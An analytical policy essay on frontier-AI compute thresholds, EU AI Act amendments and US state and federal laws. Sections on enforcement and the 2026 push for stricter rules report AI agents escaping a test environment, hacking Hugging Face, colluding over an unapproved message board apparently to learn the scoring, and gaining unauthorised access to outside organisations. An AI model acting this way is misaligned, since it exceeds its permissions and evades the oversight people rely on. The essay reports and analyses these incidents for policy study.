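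Like the $50 billion bank threshold, the 10^25 threshold was partly a political settlement. The Act defines the tier by what a model can do and makes no exception for European developers, so raising the threshold would be erosion if it released a European model as capable as the leading American ones. This holds even if the negotiators privately expected the tier to exclude European firms, which a government could cite to claim that a higher threshold restores the original bargain.

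### How the Commission can change the tier's coverage

The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, without a new law. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council have three months to object to such an act, and either can extend that period by another three months. If the Commission sent them a higher threshold in January 2027, it could apply from April, or from July with an extension. It could apply sooner if both said they would not object.

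The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024. It then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal, and either can revoke it at any time. Under the EU treaties, Parliament can block a particular change only if a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, vote to object, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. Congress had to pass a law to raise the bank threshold, but the Commission can make a change itself unless Parliament or the Council blocks it. This is closer to the Federal Reserve's power after 2018 to lighten the rules on its own for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets.

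The Commission can also add a model to the tier by designating it even though it is below the threshold, or exclude one by accepting the provider's rebuttal. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary published by Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a rebuttal has to rest on the model's capabilities. On that reading, a provider could not succeed just by showing that few people use its model.

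The Commission can offset a higher threshold by designating models that fall below it. It could also shrink the tier without changing the threshold, by repeatedly accepting providers' arguments that models above it do not pose systemic risks. The threshold alone therefore doesn't show whether coverage has shrunk.

### From calls for a pause to the Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models, whose rules were due to start that August, as well as high-risk systems. The Commission refused, and the rules for general-purpose models started on time.

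Four months later the Commission gave way on high-risk systems. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, would have started the high-risk duties once standards or other support became available. The Commission explained that technical standards, guidance and compliance tools were missing. Member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would check products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives December 2027 as the latest start date under the proposal for the duties due in August 2026.

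The Commission estimated that its proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs. A staff paper covered the savings and other effects, but the Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. That reasoning is hard to accept, since the proposal postponed much of the Act by more than a year and a shorter delay was an obvious alternative. By contrast, Congress had an independent estimate from the Congressional Budget Office when it raised the bank threshold.

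Negotiators for Parliament and the Council replaced the conditional start with fixed dates. The European Commission dates their agreement to 7 May 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) gives 6 May. Member states' envoys confirmed the agreement on 13 May, Parliament approved it on 16 June, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The final text is dated 8 July, less than four weeks before the first high-risk duties would have started.

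### What the law changed

Most of the changes concern high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use or by the product they are part of, with no compute threshold. The table compares the new law with the 2024 Act and shows whether each change meets the test for erosion.

| Change | Less oversight than the 2024 Act provided? |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring: duties start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 | Yes, for 16 months, and for longer in some cases |
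| High-risk AI in regulated products: duties start in August 2028 instead of August 2027 | Yes, for 12 months, and for longer in some cases |
| Machinery: the AI requirements move to the EU's separate machinery law | Not if the Commission copies them across properly by August 2028 |
| Other regulated products: the Commission can limit AI duties that product law already covers | It should not, because the law forbids a lower overall level of protection |
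| Narrower definition of a "safety component" | Perhaps slightly |
| Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines for more companies | Slightly |
| Staff training in AI: companies must support it but need not guarantee a result | Yes, slightly |
| Registration of systems that a provider has judged not to be high-risk: less information required | Yes, slightly |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | No, more |
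| The AI Office supervises more AI systems itself | No, unless the extra work crowds out other supervision |

The delays are the largest change, and some of their effects will last beyond the new dates. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. If a company launches a program for sorting job applications in March 2027, the original timetable would have required it to meet the high-risk rules from the first day. Under the new timetable, the company can keep selling the same design without meeting them, even after December 2027. Parliament and the Council confirmed that the exemption covers new copies of an old design as well as copies already sold. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Many private systems will probably lose the exemption because software changes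 often, but providers now have a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns.

The effect of the change for machinery is less certain. Manufacturers had complained about overlapping rules, and the law takes machinery out of most of the AI Act. It also requires the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery law, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. If the Commission does this on time, manufacturers will have one set of rules instead of two, and people who work near the machines will be no worse off. If it is late or leaves something out, protection will erode. Whether the overlap rule for other products erodes protection also depends on details that the Commission must settle by August 2027.

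The narrower definition of a safety component is mainly a clarification. It excludes AI that only makes a product, such as a lift or a toy, more convenient or efficient, so companies no longer have to worry that adding such a feature counts as high-risk. AI whose failure would endanger health or safety still counts.

The law also raised a size threshold, though not one for AI models. The 2024 Act gave some relief to small and medium-sized companies, which EU rules define as having fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets. The Omnibus extends much of that relief to companies with fewer than 750 employees. Parliament and the Council explained that companies which outgrow the smaller category suddenly face rules meant for large enterprises. Regional banks complained about the same cliff effect, and under the new threshold it still occurs, but at a larger company size. The change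 is not recalibration, because economic growth cannot justify tripling a headcount limit. But the relief consists mainly of simpler forms and lower caps on fines, and companies must still meet the underlying requirements.

Parliament and the Council kept two duties that the Commission had proposed to abolish, but made both lighter in the final law. One is companies' duty to train their staff in AI. The other is the duty to register systems in high-risk areas that their providers consider harmless.

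### What happened to the systemic-risk tier

The Omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the threshold, the procedure for designation and rebuttal, and the duties of model providers. It also left unchanged the Annex XIII criteria for designating smaller models, the rules that let the Commission investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models, and the date from which it could do so, 2 August 2026. Lawfare noted while the Omnibus was still under negotiation that the delay for high-risk systems did not directly affect those powers.

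A few of the changes affect general-purpose models. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a type of binding EU measure. Parliament and the Council reasoned that this step was unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publish its conclusion. Providers have the same duties as before, whether or not they sign a code, so this change does not erode the systemic-risk tier.

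A bigger change is that the AI Office is now the only supervisor for most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, such as a developer's own chatbot. It also supervises AI within the very largest online platforms and search engines. For all these systems, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to explain how a system works. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to cooperate. These powers apply to the systems and not to the underlying models, but inspectors who examine a chatbot will probably learn something about its model too.

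The Commission estimated in 2025 that its extra supervisory tasks would take 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom could come from other posts. The final law requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process. If the AI Office does not get the new staff, it may have to move people away from the systemic-risk tier, which would weaken the tier even though the law did not change its rules.

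### The dispute over missing standards

More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions attacked the Omnibus package in November 2025 as a rollback of digital rights. The case against the AI Act delay is that employers, banks and public bodies already use high-risk AI, and people whose applications these systems reject will wait longer for the protection they were promised.

The Commission replies that the duties could not have worked on the original date. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that turns a general legal requirement, such as adequate accuracy, into something an engineer can test. A company that follows it can presume that it complies with the law. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025.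 By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

This is a good reason for some delay. Without standards, a small company would have to hire lawyers and guess how to comply. Where the law requires an outside body to check a product and no such body exists yet, the company could not comply at all. Enforcing the duties on time might have produced a lot of paperwork without improving safety much.

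However, the systemic-risk tier shows that missing standards do not always require delay. General-purpose models have no harmonised standards either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. It relied on the code of practice instead and let the duties begin in August 2025. The comparison is imperfect because a few wealthy developers can help write a code and then follow it, while the high-risk rules cover thousands of companies in very different industries. Still, the Commission could have used interim guidance for at least some high-risk uses. Because it chose not to assess alternatives, it is hard to know whether that would have worked.

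Some critics think the Omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are more cosmetic than real. In this view, the EU delayed the rules without fixing them. Most of the text fits that view, since the high-risk requirements will eventually apply in much the same form. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for another delay if the standards are still incomplete in late 2027.

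Under the definition used here, the delay is erosion even if the Commission was right about the standards, because it temporarily leaves people with less protection than the 2024 Act would have. But the delay affects the rules for high-risk systems, which are separate from the Act's rules for the most powerful models, so it is not evidence that the EU has loosened its oversight of those models.

### Lobbying over the threshold

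The best-documented lobbying on the systemic-risk tier came from France and Germany, two of the three countries that had resisted binding rules in 2023. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that they were pushing for a higher threshold. At the time, the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law.

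Keeping the threshold out of the Omnibus probably protected the tier at first. If it had been included, governments could have traded a higher threshold for concessions elsewhere, and companies could have presented the increase as one more technical correction. The disadvantage is that a delegated act could raise the threshold with far less attention than the Omnibus received during months of public negotiation.

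So far the lobbying has not raised the threshold. Around May 2026, the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review", but it was unchanged in July and no new figure has been announced since. The Commission's guidance and press reports about its enforcement do not mention any model below the threshold that it has designated as posing systemic risk, or any model above the threshold that it has released from the tier. However, a provider could be contesting its place in the tier without the public knowing, because rebuttals may contain trade secrets.

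On present evidence, the Commission has not weakened the tier by leaving the threshold unchanged. The fixed threshold covers more models each year, and the Commission can still designate a leading model that falls below it. The theory that organized interests weaken rules over time correctly predicts the heavy pressure on the threshold. It explains less well why the Commission resisted that pressure for more than a year but agreed to delay the rules for high-risk systems. One possible reason is that the tier affects only a few companies, most of them American, so raising the threshold would please fewer European businesses than the delay did.

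### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had to rely on providers' cooperation in the year before it could enforce the tier's duties. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the training-data summary that the Act requires. The delay in enforcement made the tier weaker in practice than in law, but the EU had planned it from the start, so it was not a later weakening of the law.

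The Commission's new powers include demanding information, ordering a provider to reduce risks and recalling a model. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss safety practices with the provider. It may use its formal powers if these discussions are not enough. Companies that build on a model can also report its provider for breaking the rules, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

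Several incidents soon tested this approach. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name them.

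The Commission's public statements then became firmer. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October it had demanded information about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

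According to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies in November for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The only enforcement steps known by then were requests for information. The Commission had not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a restriction on any model.

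Four months is too short to call this soft enforcement, since a regulator needs facts before it can punish anyone. But the AI Office risks repeating the failure at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors kept issuing findings without making the bank act on them. If the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic reveal serious breaches and the AI Office responds only with more questions, the tier will have eroded without any change in the law.

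A legal gap may limit what the AI Office can do. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and a model can do damage long before then. But a provider may have to notify the Commission about a model before training begins, so some of the Act's obligations can apply before release. If the courts find a gap, it will date from the original Act. Parliament and the Council had already finished the Omnibus when the break-in at Hugging Face took place.

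Staffing is a more immediate limit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. By comparison, the Federal Reserve had about twenty supervisors for Silicon Valley Bank alone. At least 34 models worldwide are known to be above 10^25 FLOP, so the EU has roughly one evaluator per model, though not all of those models are in use in Europe. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

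Pour Demain and other groups also wrote an open letter to EU leaders in November, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They pointed out that the tier's most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including the compute figures that determine whether a model is presumed to be in the tier.

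## Have compute thresholds in US law been weakened?

US lawmakers have mostly set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. That number hasn't changed since it first appeared in a 2023 executive order, but the duties attached to it have. A new president revoked the first set, a governor vetoed the second, and three states have since passed lighter ones that Congress may override.

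### The federal reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required any company developing a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about its training plans, its protections against theft of the model and its safety test results. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because even a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Neither California nor New York later copied this lower threshold.

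Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, so Congress never voted on the threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would turn the requirement into quarterly reports, but did not finalize it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service). Four weeks later xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

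The repeal was erosion because it removed the reporting duty without replacing it. The public probably lost less protection than that suggests, since the rule let the government demand reports but not stop a dangerous model. Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that nothing in the order authorizes a mandatory licence or clearance before release.

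### California's vetoed bill and its successor

In August 2024 the California legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have imposed much heavier duties. The bill would have required a developer to be able to shut a covered model down completely, to write and follow a safety protocol, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

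The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer would reach $100 million only at about 1.4 × 10^26. If the price of computing then halved, $100 million would buy 2.9 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would rise without any decision by a regulator. The bill also indexed the $100 million to consumer prices, which would have raised the threshold further.

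From 2027, a state agency could have reset the compute figure with a new board's approval, but it could not have changed the cost test. If better methods had let a developer train a dangerous model for $20 million, the agency could not have covered that model by lowering the compute threshold, however far.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and said that a state law might be justified if Congress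 did not act.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose work led to SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He signed the bill exactly a year after the veto, even though it kept the 10^26 threshold and added another test of size. So the threshold was probably not his main objection, or at least not one he held to. The clearest change was in the duties, since SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information. His two decisions are therefore easier to reconcile on Heim and Koessler's view that a crude measure should trigger only light duties.

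The law has two tiers, according to the full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Any developer above the 10^26-operation threshold must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments. They must also report to the state's emergency office on risks from models they use internally.

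SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model and no mandatory audits. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law also covers fewer companies that adapt other developers' models. SB 1047 would have covered a company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, whereas SB 53 covers a developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

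Revenue is an odd test for finding dangerous developers. Legislators used it to avoid burdening small companies, but a company with low revenue can have a very large budget. Suppose a start-up has raised $5 billion from investors, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had $100 million in revenue last year. It would have only the lighter duties, although it could afford the heavier ones and its model may be as capable as any competitor's.

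California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes that keep the law focused on the frontier. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Only the legislature can change the threshold, so officials cannot quietly loosen it, as they might have under SB 1047, or quickly tighten it. The department must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes, so a higher federal threshold could lead it to recommend a higher one for California.

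Unlike the European Commission, the state cannot designate individual models that fall below its compute threshold. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-5 below that threshold, so if they are right, the law would not treat it as a frontier model.

### New York's amendments and the Illinois audit

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with much the same threshold as SB 1047. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model, if they had similar abilities and cost more than $5 million. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* adds that the duties fell on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models.

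Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it. She complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's.

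The amendment to New York's RAISE Act kept the 10^26 threshold but weakened the law in three ways. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it narrowed the upper tier by replacing a test based on computing costs with California's $500 million revenue test, and it cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also adopted California's definition of a covered model, dropping a clause on distilled models that was one of the few attempts in any compute law to cover models that get their abilities from larger ones.

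But the amendment also extended the law's reach. A developer that trains a model with 10^26 operations for $70 million would have been exempt from the original Act, but now has at least the basic duties. The state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, gained broad powers to write and enforce rules. On balance, the amendment weakened the version that legislators had passed, because the strictest duties cover fewer developers and the penalties for breaking them are lower. The original version never took effect, though, so no developer was released from a duty it already had.

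Illinois then went further than either state with its law of 6 July 2026, which follows the same structure but is the first to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, and the penalties match New York's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California had dropped the audit requirement from its bill, and within a year Illinois made it law. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

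The table shows each threshold, including those in a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

| Measure | Number | Main duties | Who is covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | Report training plans, security and test results | Any company developing such a model | Rescinded January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million in computing | Safety protocol, shutdown, yearly audit, ban on unreasonably risky release | Developers of such models | Vetoed September 2024 |
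| California SB 53 | 10^26; $500 million revenue for the upper tier | Basic facts and incident reports; risk plan and assessments in the upper tier | Developers above 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | 10^26 and $100 million; $5 million for distilled models | Safety protocol and incident reports | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | Replaced before it took effect |
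| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26; $500 million revenue for the upper tier | Similar to California's, with a state regulator | Developers above 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Follows the same structure | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit | Large frontier developers for the audit | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |
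| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10^26; two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Reports, then audits, then continuous outside assessment | Developers above 10^26 | Proposed |

No compute threshold was in force in US law in January 2025, but three states will have one by January 2027. The state laws are weaker than their first drafts, but together they provide much more oversight than the federal reporting rule did.

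### How federal preemption could remove a tier

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can set a floor, as it did with the minimum wage, which states may raise but not lower, or a ceiling, which states may not exceed.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress, through an order of 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)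 notes that New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act after this order.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement that a state law could be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC seems right that a president cannot cancel a state law by order, but a lawsuit or the loss of federal money can still pressure a state into weakening its law. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. The 2024 act had no compute threshold, but the same pressure could weaken a law that does.

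Congress has the clearer power to preempt state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

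In July, the frontier part became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In exchange, the bill would create three federal tiers.

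- Every developer above 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published risk plan and a yearly audit.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would need continuous assessment by an organization that the Commerce Department had licensed.

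Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earned $600 million last year and has spent $900 million on AI development over three years. California law puts it in the upper tier, so it must publish a risk plan and follow it. Under the federal bill, it would fall $100 million short of the second tier and have only the basic duties. If the bill also displaced California's law, the company would lose its heavier duties, even though the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds would remain in the state's statutes.

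If the start-up with $5 billion from investors had spent $2 billion of that money, it would instead face more oversight, because it would be in the second federal tier, while California gives it only the lighter duties. The largest developers would also face more oversight than any state now requires. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days, and a company that disobeyed could have to pay $10 million a day. Federal preemption would therefore erode oversight for some developers and greatly increase it for others.

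The bill's rule for updating the thresholds is harder to defend. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let a Commerce official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the official raised the compute threshold to 10^27, no model with a public estimate would remain above it, and the ban on state obligations would probably stop California from imposing its own requirements on the models no longer covered.

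As safeguards, the official would have to choose the level that best covers models that present catastrophic risk, review it at least every two years and publish the reasons, and wait 180 days before a change took effect. A court could strike down an increase that ignored these conditions, but nobody could use the procedure to extend the law to a cheap and dangerous model.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. The bill will expire if it has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Democrats will then control the House. Broadband Breakfast reports that the sponsors are already changing their approach, and that on 19 November Trahan published a new summary calling for a federal floor, which would leave stronger state laws in force. The invented company would therefore keep its California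 duties. Someone would still have to decide which law is stronger when, for example, one has a shorter reporting deadline and the other requires audits.

### Political spending on AI laws

AI companies and investors are spending far more on politics than Silicon Valley Bank spent on lobbying before the 2018 bank law. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants a single national standard in place of state laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections through its own committees.

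On the other side, Anthropic announced the same month that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who also leads ARI, co-founded the group. Together, Leading the Future's total and Meta's planned spending against strict state laws came to $190 million, 9.5 times Anthropic's contribution in favour of them. This ratio is rough because the sums date from before most of the 2026 campaign and both camps had other donors. The money also supports candidates with views on many AI issues besides compute thresholds.

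In November 2025, Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The following month, Hochul insisted on a weaker version of his law. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, but Hochul could also have wanted to match California's law, which was already available as a model. The Illinois law is evidence against a simple link between money and outcomes. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it while trade groups criticized it. OpenAI therefore backed a strict state law while its president was helping to fund a campaign against such laws.

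### The demand for stricter rules in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated through an unapproved message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

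OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in under California's threshold law. That law treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would drop the death-or-injury condition, making any loss of control over a frontier model reportable. A month after the break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, was seeking to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

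Pressure also came from inside the industry. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

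Amodei (2026) then proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside tests and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block dangerous training runs, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would go well beyond any of the state laws, which mainly make developers disclose what they do.

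Polls suggest that the public would accept stricter rules. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But these polls measure worry about AI in general, and few respondents are likely to notice if Congress adds a spending test or lets an official raise a compute threshold. In Coffee's account of bank regulation, organized interests win this kind of technical change.

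The Hugging Face break-in is AI regulation's closest equivalent so far to a bank failure. Lawmakers responded by proposing stricter rules, as the cycle theory predicts. But the break-in cannot explain all of the tightening, because they had already begun to strengthen the laws. Illinois enacted its audit requirement on 6 July, and Obernolte and Trahan had published their federal draft in June.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The charge is worth taking seriously because a large developer can gain from a law that covers it. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing risk plans voluntarily. Making such plans compulsory adds little burden for those companies and binds a rival that would rather not publish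 one. A yearly audit costing $5 million would also take 1% of revenue from a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, but only 0.1% from one with $5 billion.

A high threshold can suit large developers too. It exempts start-ups, many of which buy access to the large developers' models, and so reduces opposition to the law. It also exempts any cheaper models that the large developers keep below the threshold.

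The charge fits some proposals better than others. Amodei's waiting period and the power to block training would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, including his own. A leading company might still welcome a rule that also slowed its competitors. The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers only companies with billions of dollars in revenue, so it would do little to keep start-ups out. Its original ban on state obligations would have benefited large developers more clearly, because they could have followed one federal law instead of three state ones.

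## Does heightened oversight harm competitiveness?

Critics of heightened oversight usually complain that it makes a whole industry or country less competitive, though some rules help large firms by burdening their smaller rivals. The critics may mean that firms spend money on compliance that they would otherwise invest, that firms stay small or move abroad to escape a threshold, or that customers and investors go to countries with lighter rules. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a costly rule that applies equally to domestic and foreign firms may raise prices without helping any foreign rival.

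### Draghi's criticism of the AI Act

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, made the most influential recent version of the argument in Europe. His September 2024 report examined why the EU's economy was falling behind. The European Commission followed it in January 2025 with an economic plan called the Competitiveness Compass, according to its *The Draghi report* (2025).

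Draghi's report criticized the compute threshold directly. It cited the extra duties for models above a set amount of computing power as an example of EU laws that try to prevent harm in advance, and added that some of the most advanced models already exceeded the threshold.

A year later, in a speech in Brussels, Draghi called the AI Act a source of uncertainty, but said that its first rules had caused no major complications and that the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified responsibilities (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, 2025). He was now worried about the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health. *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech* (Markeviciute, 2025) lists a pause in those rules among his main requests, along with telecoms reform, deeper changes to EU data protection law and public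 purchasing that favours European firms.

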